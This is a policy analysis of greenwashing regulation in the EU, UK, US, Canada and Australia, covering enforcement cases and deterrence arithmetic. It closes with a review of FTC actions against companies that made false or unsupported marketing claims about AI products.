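Under the Green Guides, a company may award itself a seal, but it must disclose this and say which specific benefits the seal covers. In the FTC's examples, the outcome depends on what buyers would assume about the certifier's independence. A seal from "The Forest Products Industry Association" is probably acceptable because the name shows that the industry runs it. A "Certified Non-Toxic" seal is deceptive if manufacturers can veto changes to the standard, even if outsiders hold most of the seats on the certifier's board.

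Even when a product's certification is genuine, the FTC requires the seller to have evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys. If an independent body has tested a paint only for low chemical emissions but its seal shows a globe, buyers may think the paint is good for the environment in general, and the seller has to correct that impression.

### Checking claims before publication

All of these rules let sellers publish a claim without prior approval. The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed on 22 March 2023, would have introduced prior verification. Sellers would have had to assess each claim and get approval from an independent, officially accredited verifier before publishing it.

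Requiring verification before a claim is published is a heavier burden than requiring a company to hold evidence. Suppose a paint maker has an excellent study showing that its new paint contains 30% less solvent. Under the American rule, it can advertise the figure the same day. Under the Commission's proposal, it would have broken the law by doing so before a verifier had approved the claim, even though the claim was true and the evidence sound.

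The idea had broad support at first. The European Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024 by 467 votes to 65, with 74 abstentions. The governments in the Council agreed on theirs that June, with several changes to make the rules less burdensome. They wanted a simplified procedure for less complex claims, with no third-party check. The Council of the EU (2024) also proposed that verifiers examine only the evidence, not how the seller communicated it, and that firms get 36 months to prepare instead of 24.

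If verifiers had checked only the evidence, one could have approved the solvent study without seeing the advertisement, and the paint maker could then have printed the figure beside a picture of a mountain stream. Any challenge to the picture would have had to rely on the general ban on misleading advertising.

Negotiations between Parliament and Council on the EU Green Claims Directive began in January 2025 and broke down within six months. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025), the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, asked the environment commissioner in a letter on 18 June to withdraw the proposal, calling its procedures "overly complex". Two days later the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The third round of talks, due on 23 June, did not take place.

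The immediate dispute was over microenterprises, the smallest class of business. According to Fashion Dive, Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's two negotiators, said he did not understand the withdrawal because Parliament agreed that microenterprises should be exempt. It was also uncertain whether the Commission had the legal right to withdraw the proposal. Euronews (2025) cited a 2015 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal, but only in justified cases such as deadlock between the institutions. Euronews suggested that this was not such a case.

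The proposal then stalled for more than a year. On 4 November 2026, *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026) announced that the Commission would propose to withdraw initiatives that had not won enough support in Parliament and Council. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) counted 18 such initiatives. WKÖ welcomed the withdrawal of the green-claims proposal as definitive. The official explanation is lack of support, but the talks had stopped after the Commission's own earlier announcement, so the Commission was partly responsible for the deadlock.

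Rainer Trefelik, who heads the chamber's trade division, argued that the directive as a whole would only have led firms to drop their claims or caused products to disappear from the shelves. The chamber had an interest in making this argument, since its members would have paid for the analyses and checks. But the objection has some merit, because verification fees would have added to testing costs, which already burden small firms most.

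The withdrawal leaves a gap in the EU's scheme, because Directive 2024/825 anticipated that later laws would set additional requirements for environmental claims. The directive pushes sellers to replace "eco-friendly" with statements such as "30% less water", but it doesn't specify how to measure the water. Two manufacturers can therefore calculate the same saving differently, and each can defend its method. Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, described the result as a ban on unfounded claims that leaves companies no clear way to prove theirs true. Independent checking remains in two areas, the monitoring of private labels and the review of promises about the future.

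### Canada's duty and its retreat

Canada's amendments of June 2024 took effect immediately and set different rules for claims about products and claims about businesses. A seller who advertises a product's environmental benefits must base the claim on an adequate and proper test, the same wording that already applied to performance claims. A claim about the environmental benefits of a business or its activities needed "adequate and proper substantiation" under an internationally recognised methodology. The burden of proof is again on the seller.

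A cement company that claimed to have cut its plants' emissions by a fifth could defend the claim if it had calculated the cut under an established international standard for counting emissions. The claim would fail if the company had invented its own formula, even a sensible one. The law didn't list the acceptable methods, and companies complained that they couldn't tell which ones counted. From June 2025, private parties could also ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases, which made the uncertainty more expensive for companies.

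In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government concluded that parts of the new provisions were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some firms to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Its budget bill, C-15, proposed removing the reference to internationally recognised methodology and restricting the private right to bring greenwashing cases. It kept the requirement for adequate substantiation and left the burden of proof on the seller.

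Canada and the EU both retreated from requirements that told sellers how to prove a claim or made them prove it to someone in advance, but both kept the principle that sellers must be able to support their claims. The EU still applied its stricter rules on wording, which took effect five weeks before the Commission gave up on verification. *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) describes these rules as more prescriptive than the ones they replaced.

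### Guidance and new duties

The FTC can't sue a company for breaking the Green Guides, which it described in 2012 as "not independently enforceable". It has to prove in court that the advertisement was deceptive under Section 5, and a company may depart from the Guides if it satisfies Section 5 in some other way. The UK's code similarly explains what the CMA thinks consumer law already requires, and the fines come from the statute.

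Guidance can become law if a legislature adopts it. California has written the Green Guides into its statute on environmental advertising, under which a company can defend itself by showing that its claim conforms to them.

The EU's blacklist changes what an authority has to prove. Suppose a company sells a phone case with only the word "eco-friendly" on the box. In the United States, the FTC would have to prove deception, beginning with how reasonable buyers understood the word. The company could answer with a survey showing that buyers took it to mean only "made of recycled plastic", which is true of the case. In the EU, the survey would be irrelevant, because the authority needs to establish only that the claim is generic, that the box doesn't explain it and that the company has no recognised excellent environmental performance to rely on.

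Lewis Silkin's *Are you ready to empower consumers for the green transition* (2026) counts 12 such additions to the blacklist. Four concern environmental claims and labels. A fifth bans sellers from presenting a legal requirement for all products in a category as a special feature of their own product, such as by advertising that it lacks a chemical that is already illegal. The other seven deal with durability, repair and software.

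An agency can write guidance on its own authority, so the FTC or the CMA could publish worked examples for "AI-assisted" labels without waiting for a legislature. They could revise the examples as the technology changed, although the FTC has not revised its Green Guides in 14 years, which would be a long time for a text about AI. Guidance also lets an honest seller with an unusual product argue its case. But the agency must prove deception separately in every enforcement action.

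A blacklist entry is quicker to enforce but harder to write. The EU's ban on general green claims has an exception for official excellence, which relies on measures that existed before the ban, such as the Ecolabel and the energy classes. No official scale ranks rice cookers by the quality of their AI. The exception for specific explanations would be easier to copy because it needs no benchmark. A rule could forbid a bare "AI-assisted" and allow "AI-assisted: a trained model adjusts the last ten minutes of heating". The rule against claiming for a whole product what is true of only a part would not need a benchmark either, since the maker knows which functions the model controls. Prior verification would be the hardest to carry over, because it would need accredited testers, and an approval could go out of date as soon as the seller changed the model.

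One of the EU's new entries already covers AI products, although it was aimed at phones that slow down after an update. It bars traders from withholding the fact that a software update will make a device work worse. If a robot vacuum maker knows that a new AI model is worse at recognising socks, it now has to tell EU customers before inviting them to install it.

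## What enforcement against greenwashing has achieved

The EU's stricter wording rules are too new for their effect on advertising to be known. The record so far comes mostly from older bans on misleading claims, which authorities have enforced through individual cases and through sweeps, or checks of many advertisements or websites at once.

### How common misleading claims were

*Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study by two consultancies for the European Commission, examined a random sample of 1,305 products and services in online shops and 1,616 advertisements across 15 EU countries. Environmental claims appeared in 80% of them, counting pictures of trees and green or blue backgrounds as implicit claims. Only 35% made an explicit claim in words or a logo. The people who checked the pages judged that 23% contained at least one potentially misleading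 claim, equal to about two-thirds of the share with an explicit claim.

National legal experts then examined 150 of the claims more closely, asking whether each was clear, whether it was accurate and whether the public could verify the evidence for it. They judged 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated. A claim counted as potentially misleading if it failed any of these tests, and 80 claims (53%) did.

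The European Commission's *Green claims* page generalises the result to all green claims, describing 53% of them as vague, misleading or unfounded. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 150 claims. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The experts also counted a claim as substantiated only if the firm explained it sufficiently on the package, on its website or when asked. A firm with a sound laboratory report could have failed because its customer service was slow to reply. The count of 61 unsubstantiated claims therefore reflects the evidence that outsiders could obtain more than the evidence that firms had.

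In January 2021 the European Commission published *Screening of websites for ‘greenwashing’*, the results of a sweep in which national consumer authorities checked websites selling clothes, cosmetics, household equipment and other goods. After a broader screening, the authorities picked out 344 seemingly dubious claims. For 59% of these, the trader had provided no easily accessible evidence, and 37% used vague terms such as "conscious" or "eco-friendly". The authorities had reason to believe that 42% might be false or deceptive.

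The percentages in the press release apply only to claims that officials already suspected, although its headline was "half of green claims lack evidence". If officials had screened a hypothetical 2,000 claims to find the 344, the 144 would be about 7% of the total. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, also reported that a parallel UK-led international sweep covered close to 500 websites and found about four in ten possibly misleading.

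In the first quarter of 2025, the Korea Consumer Agency monitored seven large online marketplaces and some community platforms and found 168 advertising violations. Asia Business Daily's *The Betrayal of "Eco-Friendly Detergents" on Open Markets* (2025) reports that 97 of them, or 57.7%, were misleading eco-friendly claims, and 48 were false medical claims. The 57.7% is a share of violations, so estimating how common misleading eco-friendly claims were on the marketplaces would also require the number of advertisements checked.

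Household chemicals such as detergents and air fresheners accounted for 36 of the 97 claims. South Korean law bans words such as "non-toxic" and "environmentally friendly" outright on chemical products that need safety confirmation. The ban makes violations easy to spot, which may partly explain the high count, but dozens of sellers were still using the words. The agency had the advertisements revised or deleted.

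### Why the figures show no trend

These results don't show that misleading claims have become less common. In the EU, experts judged 53% of claims misleading in 2020 and authorities judged 42% misleading in 2021, but the experts assessed claims from a general inventory, while the authorities assessed claims they had already found suspicious, and the two groups applied different tests. The Korea Consumer Agency's 97 violations in early 2025 and its 53 "eco-leather" advertisements that November also came from checks of different products.

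The 2020 inventory would be a good baseline for measuring the effect of the EU's new rules, because McGuinn and colleagues specified 52 products and services and recorded the claims on each. If a second team checked the same categories in 2027 with the same criteria, the Commission could see whether the 23% had fallen. It would still need a comparison with a market that the rules don't cover, because advertising also changes for other reasons. For example, a drop in the number of "eco-friendly" packages might only mean that shoppers had become more interested in price.

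There was even less evidence before these studies. A 2014 study for the European Commission described proactive surveillance of environmental claims as "rather limited" and found that some inspectors had limited knowledge of how the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applied to such claims.

### What the cases turned on

The best-known cases of 2022 to 2025 ended in quite different ways.

| Firms | What was wrong | How long it took | Cost to the firm |
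|---|---|---|---|
| Kohl's and Walmart (US, 2022) | Rayon sold as bamboo, with false claims about clean production; both firms settled | 12 years from the FTC's first warning | $2.5 million and $3 million, or about 0.013% and 0.0005% of a year's sales |
| ASOS, Boohoo and Asda (UK, 2024) | Suspected vague claims and unclear criteria for "green" ranges | 20 months from the start of the investigation | No fine |
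| Vanguard (Australia, 2024) | False claims about screening a fund's investments | 14 months from the start of court proceedings | A$12.9 million |
| Clorox (Australia, 2025) | False claim that bags contained plastic from the sea | 12 months from the start of court proceedings | A$8.25 million, or 6.7% of a year's Australian sales |
| Shein (Italy, 2025) | Vague or misleading claims about recyclability and emissions | About 10 months from the start of the investigation | €1 million, or less than 0.1% of a year's European sales |

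Manufacturers can make rayon fibre from bamboo, but the process uses toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants. The FTC alleged that since at least January 2015 Kohl's and Walmart had each sold at least two dozen rayon items as bamboo, some with claims that they were made without harmful chemicals. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2022) notes that the FTC had warned both retailers in 2010 that selling rayon as bamboo was illegal. The FTC could seek penalties because it had ruled such conduct deceptive in an earlier written decision and it alleged that the retailers knew this.

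The FTC called the two sums "by far the largest penalties in this area". Walmart sells about $570 billion of goods and services a year, so its $3 million penalty equals less than three minutes of sales. Comparing the penalties with sales of the "bamboo" items would be fairer, but those figures are not public for either company. But the settlements do require both retailers to substantiate any claim that a textile is bamboo or has environmental benefits because it is bamboo.

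In the UK, the CMA began investigating ASOS, Boohoo and Asda's clothing brand George in July 2022. Its concerns included entire ranges branded as sustainable, according to its *Fashion greenwashing* case page. The firms signed undertakings in March 2024 without admitting that they had broken the law, which only a court could decide at the time. Under the statute in force since April 2025, the CMA could fine a firm such as ASOS, which had global revenue of £3.5 billion in 2023, up to about £350 million.

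According to the CMA's *Green claims*, the undertakings require the firms to replace words such as "eco" and "responsible" with specific ones such as "organic", and to display the percentage of recycled or organic fibre. The firms must also publish the criteria for any environmental range and keep out products that don't meet them. A customer who filters a website for recycled trousers should see only trousers made mostly from recycled materials. The CMA also wrote to the rest of the sector, and its chief executive said that millions of shoppers could now have confidence in the claims they saw. This was a prediction, since the firms had only just signed and had not yet reported on their compliance.

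Italy's competition authority fined the online clothing company Shein in August 2025. It objected to claims about recyclable clothing that were inconsistent with the fibres Shein used, and to promises of lower emissions made while Shein's emissions were rising. It also objected to vague wording, but it could refute the main claims with facts about the company.

In Vanguard's case, the fund manager had advertised a bond fund to investors as ethically conscious without researching or screening a significant proportion of its investments against its ethical criteria. Ashurst's *Australia's greenwashing regulatory landscape* (2026) lists two similar penalties against pension providers: A$11.3 million for Mercer in 2024 and A$10.5 million for Active Super in 2025. Both had claimed to exclude industries such as gambling and coal mining but held investments in them.

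### The Clorox case

Clorox's Australian company sold kitchen and garbage bags labelled "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled" from June 2021 to July 2023. The bags were blue, and the packets showed a wave. The recycled half of the plastic came from communities in Indonesia with no formal waste collection, up to 50 kilometres from the shore. Recyclers call this material "ocean bound" because it might otherwise have ended up in the sea.

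Neskovcin (2025), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Clorox Australia Pty Limited*, found that the supplier had told Clorox in April 2021 that the plastic contained essentially no material recovered from the ocean. At least two senior managers wanted the front of the packet to say "ocean bound". Clorox agreed to the change but launched the bags before making it, because repackaging them would have delayed the sale. The new packets carried the words "ocean bound plastic" in small type under the same large headline, and Clorox later admitted that the new packets also misled buyers.

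Neskovcin accepted that Clorox had no deliberate strategy to mislead and that it believed its bags would help reduce plastic in the ocean. She still took the managers' involvement into account when setting the penalty. Clorox also had to pay A$200,000 towards the regulator's costs, run a compliance programme for three years and publish a corrective notice.

According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), consumers had little or no ability to check Clorox's claim about its plastic, as one would expect of a credence attribute. However, a duty to hold evidence would have added little to this case, because Clorox already held good evidence, which contradicted the claim on the packet. The company's own records showed where the plastic came from and Clorox admitted the rest, so the ACCC did not need to run a test.

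The other penalties in the table also rested mainly on false statements. Regulators would have less reason to pursue a firm that had merely failed to test a true claim, because a court would have less harm to punish. In the United States, a first failure to have a reasonable basis for a claim also normally leads to an order and no penalty. Because regulators choose their cases, the table is better evidence of which claims are easiest to punish than of which problems are most common. McGuinn and colleagues' experts found more claims unsubstantiated than inaccurate.

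### Cases in 2026

Cases about environmental claims that allegedly lack evidence have begun to reach the Australian courts. The ACCC is suing Edgewell, which makes Banana Boat and Hawaiian Tropic sunscreens, over the claim "reef friendly". It alleges that the company had no reasonable scientific basis for the claim and that the sunscreens contained ingredients known to harm marine life. Edgewell argues that they contained none of the ingredients that Hawaii has banned for damaging coral. The parties disagree about both the science and the meaning of "reef friendly", which a buyer might reasonably expect to cover more than the ingredients banned by one state.

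In a current case, the ACCC alleges that Australian Gas Networks' "Love Gas" campaign misled people by suggesting that the gas in its network would be renewable within a generation. No one can test that prediction yet, so the dispute is about whether the company had reasonable grounds for making it. The company denies making such a broad claim, and points to its own targets, government support and the hydrogen blend it already supplies to some homes.

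A third dispute, over a fund run by Fiducian, also concerns a lack of evidence. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, alleges that Fiducian promised investments that were positive for society and the environment, but placed the money with other managers and never asked them which shares they held. Ashurst reported that by 30 March 2026 Fiducian had agreed to make admissions, though the parties had not settled their scope.

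In June 2026 the ACCC also sued Grill'd, a burger chain with more than 170 restaurants. The Star's *Australian watchdog takes burger chain Grill'd to court over donation claims* (2026) reports that the chain had advertised that it would donate A$1 towards tree planting for every burger sold on a Tuesday. The ACCC alleges this was misleading. The promotion ran from January 2021 to April 2024, so the case began more than two years after it ended.

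Private campaigners have had less success challenging long-range promises. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported that on 17 February 2026 the Federal Court dismissed a greenwashing case by the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility against Santos, a fossil-fuel producer. Courts seem more willing to punish false statements about what is in a product than optimistic statements about 2040.

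### Does a penalty cancel the gain?

A company has no financial reason to stop making a false claim if it expects to gain more from the claim than it expects to lose. In a hypothetical example, a firm sells 100,000 units of a product with a false claim on the box, which lets it charge $20 more per unit and earn an extra $2 million. If regulators penalize one false claim in 20, the penalty must be $40 million ($2 million divided by 0.05) for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

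A $2 million penalty would take back the full premium from one false claim, but a firm that made 20 such claims and was penalized once would earn $40 million and pay $2 million. Better detection reduces the penalty needed to offset the gains. If regulators pursued one false claim in four, $8 million would be enough.

Australian law lets a court set the maximum penalty at three times the benefit, among other measures. In the example that would be $6 million, which cancels the gain only if regulators pursue at least one false claim in three. The alternative, a fixed maximum, matters more for cheap goods. It was A$10 million per contravention when Clorox launched its bags and A$50 million from November 2022. The ACCC puts it at A$100 million for conduct since 28 March 2026. These fixed maximums could allow a $40 million penalty, though a court would not necessarily impose one that large.

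Penalties based on a small percentage of sales work badly here. Suppose the product in the example sells for $120, including the $20 premium. Japan's normal surcharge of 3% on total sales of $12 million would be $360,000. The firm would keep more than four-fifths of its gain even if the regulator caught it every time.

By the same calculation, Clorox's A$8.25 million penalty comes to about A$3.75 a packet across 2.2 million units. If a false claim like this were certain to be penalised, the penalty would cancel any extra profit up to that amount, which is probably more than a company can add to the price of a packet of bin bags. If the chance of a penalty were one in 20, it would cancel only about 19 cents a packet. Clorox's documents show that it wanted buyers to pay a premium and expected a better gross margin than on its ordinary bags, but the judgment does not give the size of that margin.

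Nobody knows the real chance of a penalty. Ashurst lists four concluded penalty cases by the two Australian regulators, but in the 2021 sweep alone, European authorities suspected about 144 claims of being deceptive, and their next step was to contact the companies. A one-in-20 chance could therefore be an overestimate.

The example also leaves out several costs. A firm under investigation pays lawyers, may have to scrap its packaging and can lose customers, and the extra $20 is not all profit if the product costs more to make. Including these costs would lower the penalty needed. A small firm can't pay $40 million, so the threat stops growing once the penalty exceeds what the firm owns. The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the claim is false. If the seller has never checked, a demand for evidence may do more than a larger fine.

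Sweeps raise the chance of detection at a low cost per advertisement, but they usually end in a correction and no payment. If a sweep finds the false claim after the firm has sold half of its 100,000 units, the firm loses the premium on the rest but keeps the $1 million in premiums it has already collected. The firm therefore makes the most money by making the false claim and deleting it when told to.

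### What changed after enforcement

Enforcement changed the behavior of the firms it targeted. Clorox withdrew its bags in July 2023, after it learned of the ACCC's investigation and nine months before the case began. By the time ASOS signed its undertakings, the CMA described the company's "Responsible edit" as a former range. Korean sellers revised or deleted the advertisements that the Consumer Agency found.

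Enforcement's effect on other sellers is much less certain, but it matters most because regulators will never reach most sellers. The bamboo cases are discouraging because two of America's largest retailers allegedly kept selling rayon as bamboo for years after a written warning in 2010. The warning may have stopped others, whom the FTC then had no reason to sue.

Allens' *Greenwashing enforcement trends and guidance on sustainability collaborations* notes that the ACCC's first successful greenwashing outcome, in 2023, concerned yoghurt tubs that Moo Premium Foods had advertised as "100% ocean plastic". That came too late to influence Clorox's launch in 2021. Someone could have tested whether the two outcomes changed the market by counting the "ocean plastic" labels in Australian shops before 2023 and again after April 2025, and comparing the counts with those from a country where no regulator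 had acted.

The UK undertakings also lack before-and-after evidence. ASOS, Boohoo and Asda must report to the CMA on their own compliance, which may show whether those three retailers kept their promises but not whether the open letter changed the rest of the industry. Regulators could check the wider effect of such a letter by counting how many garments on other retailers' websites carry an unexplained word such as "sustainable", both before and after it goes out. They could build this count into any new guidance at little expense. The sweeps described here were designed to find offenders rather than to measure change.

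Without such a comparison, neither supporters nor critics of enforcement can claim much. Supporters can point to penalties and corrected advertisements, while critics can point to how often sweeps still find problems. Many bad claims in a sweep could mean that the rules have failed or that inspectors have become better at finding them.

### Greenhushing

Enforcement can also suppress true claims. In greenhushing, a firm stays silent about its true environmental merits for fear of legal trouble. Buyers lose information, and the honest firm loses the sales that would have repaid its investment in a cleaner product.

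In the deterrence example, suppose an honest rival spends $1.5 million to make its product meet the claim and earns the same $2 million premium, for a profit of $500,000. If regulators investigate one claim in 20, and an honest firm, if investigated, has a one-in-ten chance of losing because its records are poor or the judge reads the claim differently, a $40 million penalty costs it $200,000 on average, or 40% of its profit. A cautious manager might leave the claim off the box, and would then have no reason to spend the $1.5 million. Penalties large enough to deter false claims therefore need to come with rules clear enough for honest firms to know they are safe.

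Firms' silence about their sustainable practices is hard to measure, because a researcher has to know what a firm does as well as what it advertises. In a 2017 study, Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond compared the sustainability audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with their websites, and found that the websites mentioned only 30% of the firms' sustainable practices. They attributed the silence to the owners' beliefs about what their guests wanted, so their idea of greenhushing is broader than silence caused by fear of the law. Because firms can also keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons, a survey that finds silent firms after a crackdown doesn't show that the crackdown silenced them all.

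The evidence that legal risk keeps companies from making true claims is weaker. Neither the Canadian government's reason for cutting back its 2024 rules nor the Austrian chamber's objection to the Green Claims Directive includes a count of true claims that disappeared.

The content of a rule probably matters as much as its severity. Firms that follow the UK undertakings must say more about their clothes, for example by replacing "responsible" with "60% recycled polyester". Canada's original rule on business claims did not list the methods it would accept, so saying nothing was the safest course.

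Researchers could test for greenhushing in the EU using public registers, which list the products that hold the EU Ecolabel whether or not the seller mentions it. If the share of certified products whose sellers advertise the certificate fell after September 2026, that would suggest firms were hiding a merit they could easily prove. If the share rose while unexplained "eco-friendly" claims became rarer, the rules would be working as intended.

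## Cases brought against AI claims

Most cases against AI claims have been brought in the United States, the largest group of them by the FTC. In September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions against firms it accused of exploiting AI hype or selling AI tools that others could use to deceive. The targets were DoNotPay, a subscription service for legal documents and advice; Rytr, which sells a writing program; and three sellers of business opportunities, packages that promise the buyer an income from a business the seller helps to set up. The FTC has since pursued sellers of security scanners, text detectors and marketing services.

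| Case | What the seller claimed | Kind of claim | The FTC's theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMG (2026) | An AI tool picked up conversations through smart devices to target advertisements | Presence | False | $930,000 from three firms |
| Growth Cave (settled 2026) | Software would automate nearly all the work of running an online course | Role | False | Ban on misrepresenting what AI will do for a product |
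| Air AI (2025, settled 2026) | An AI agent could replace sales staff, and buyers would earn large sums | Role and outcome | False, and in breach of two FTC rules | $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector was 98% accurate | Performance | False, misleading or unsubstantiated | No payment; evidence required for future claims |
| accessiBe (2025) | Its plug-in could make any website accessible to disabled people | Performance | False, misleading or unsubstantiated | $1 million |
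| Evolv (2024) | Its scanners found all weapons and beat metal detectors | Performance and comparison | False or unsupported | No payment; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | Comparison | Untested | $193,000 |

### Claims about whether AI was there and what it did

In 2023, the American media company Cox Media Group (CMG) launched a service called Active Listening. It told the small businesses that bought the service that an AI tool would, with people's consent, detect relevant conversations through their smart devices and use the voice data to target advertisements in a chosen area. The FTC alleged that CMG had no such tool, no voice data and no consent. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the companies involved bought email lists from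 data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

CMG's customers would have struggled to discover this by using the service. They could see whether the advertisements brought in business, but an ordinary email list can bring in business too.

PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026) reports that the settlement requires CMG to pay $880,000 and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, to pay $25,000 each. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. Refunds would have taken much longer without a settlement, because in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using its most direct route to federal court to recover buyers' money. If a firm has broken only the general ban in Section 5, the FTC now has to win an order in its own tribunal and then bring a second case in court.

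Growth Cave sold online education business opportunities and said that its "AI software", GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process". The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and type the messages that the software sent to potential customers. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports that the proposed orders bar the sellers from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to become more profitable, effective or efficient. The firm reads this wording as covering both false claims that a product uses AI and misleading claims about what the AI adds.

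Air AI advertised a talking agent called Odin as having "infinite memory", acting on its own across more than 5,000 applications and, unlike human sales staff, needing no training or management. The FTC alleged that the product often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. It also alleged that buyers had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask, which made the product "nearly impossible to use", as DLA Piper quotes the complaint. A buyer learns within days that such a product does not work, so the claim concerned an experience attribute. The company still took in about $19 million, according to CFO Dive, and some customers reportedly lost as much as $250,000.

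The settlement will return very little of that. The FTC suspended most of the $18 million judgment because the company and its operators could not pay. They owe $50,000, about a quarter of a cent for every dollar collected. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities. The ban is the only part of the penalty that has much effect on a firm with no money left, and it comes after the customers have paid.

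### Accuracy figures and comparisons

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model only on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In tests on non-academic text, the detector was about 53% accurate. As in the earlier example of the skin app, the claim did not match the conditions of use.

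The FTC's consumer-protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% figure is far below 98% in any case, but whether the coin-toss comparison is right depends on what the figure measures. The FTC's announcement describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, and if that content included a fair mix of human and AI writing, the comparison is right. The analysis of the order describes it as the share of AI-written text that the model classified correctly. A detector that caught 53% of AI text would be quite useful if it never flagged human writing, but worthless if it also flagged half of all human writing.

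The complaint called the 98% figure false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the FTC could have won on any of these grounds. The proposed order required Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Timeliness matters because software can change after its maker tests it. Workado also had to describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, where rivals and customers could read it. Most of the order's terms last 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence on AI performance are still developing, and expects them to require information about how a model was trained and tested.

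Absolute claims are easier to refute than percentages. accessiBe said its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard for disabled users, so a single website on which it failed would disprove the claim. The FTC's complaint alleged that the plug-in had failed in a number of instances on menus, headings, tables and images, according to the law firm Fredrikson. Buyers paid $490 a year and risked losing more, because plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that used the plug-in, claiming their websites were inaccessible. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had passed off paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

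Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons, and more than 800 American schools had them. It claimed they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. If that means half of all pupils, a school of 1,000 would have had to check about 500 harmless bags every morning, which would cancel any saving on staff.

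Evolv paid nothing, but some schools received the right to cancel multi-year contracts. The company later reported that 92% of them had stayed (*Evolv retains 92% of education clients post-FTC resolution*, 2025). The schools may have been satisfied with the scanners, or the 60 days they had to decide may have been too short to choose, buy and install a replacement. The order goes further than most, requiring Evolv to have evidence for any claim about a material aspect of its products' performance, expressly including their use of AI (FTC, 2024).

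The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", had not tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to assess its work. The case rested on this lack of testing, so the FTC did not need to find a customer with a bad contract. This is the clearest use of the reasonable-basis theory in the AI cases. The FTC also treated "robot lawyer" as a promise that the service was an adequate substitute for a lawyer, even though the phrase contains no number and a company could try to defend it as a joke.

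### How many cases concern a label

The business-opportunity cases are more alike. Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings Group, FBA Machine and Click Profit all promised buyers an income from online shops, with AI as part of the appeal. Such promises of easy money predate AI, and the FTC's staff called this kind of scheme "oldies but not-so-goodies" when they introduced Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The sums are larger than in the other cases. FBA Machine settled for $15.7 million, and the Click Profit orders came to $20.9 million, part of which the FTC suspended.

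DLA Piper counted twelve FTC AI-washing cases from the start of 2024 to August 2025, seven of which concerned business opportunities or coaching. CMG, which sold advertising services, became the thirteenth case in May 2026. Besides those seven, the cases appear to be DoNotPay, Evolv, accessiBe, Workado, CMG and IntelliVision. IntelliVision allegedly made unsupported claims that its facial-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

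Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) also counted 13 cases that August. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, wrote that the FTC had brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. That is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's finding that the Air AI case, in late August, was only the fourth that year. Fleischaker's figure probably covers the whole period.

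None of the thirteen cases concerns an ordinary household product with "AI" on the box. The closest is DoNotPay, a subscription that consumers bought for themselves. Seven of the eight most recent cases involved claims made to other businesses. Michael Atleson, a former FTC lawyer who led the Evolv case, pointed out that the agency has often protected small and medium-sized firms when they are the customers (Atleson, 2025, in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*). Each of these buyers also loses a lot of money, which makes their cases worth investigating.

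The FTC's powers may also give it more reason to pursue sellers of business opportunities than makers of "AI-assisted" products. Those sellers often break the Business Opportunity Rule or the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which require disclosures and forbid certain false claims, and breaking either rule gives the FTC a quicker way to recover money. An appliance maker with an empty "AI-assisted" label breaks only Section 5 of the FTC Act.

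### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

Unlike the others, the Rytr case did not concern a claim about AI. Rytr's program could write customer reviews, and the FTC argued in 2024 that this gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. The settlement banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

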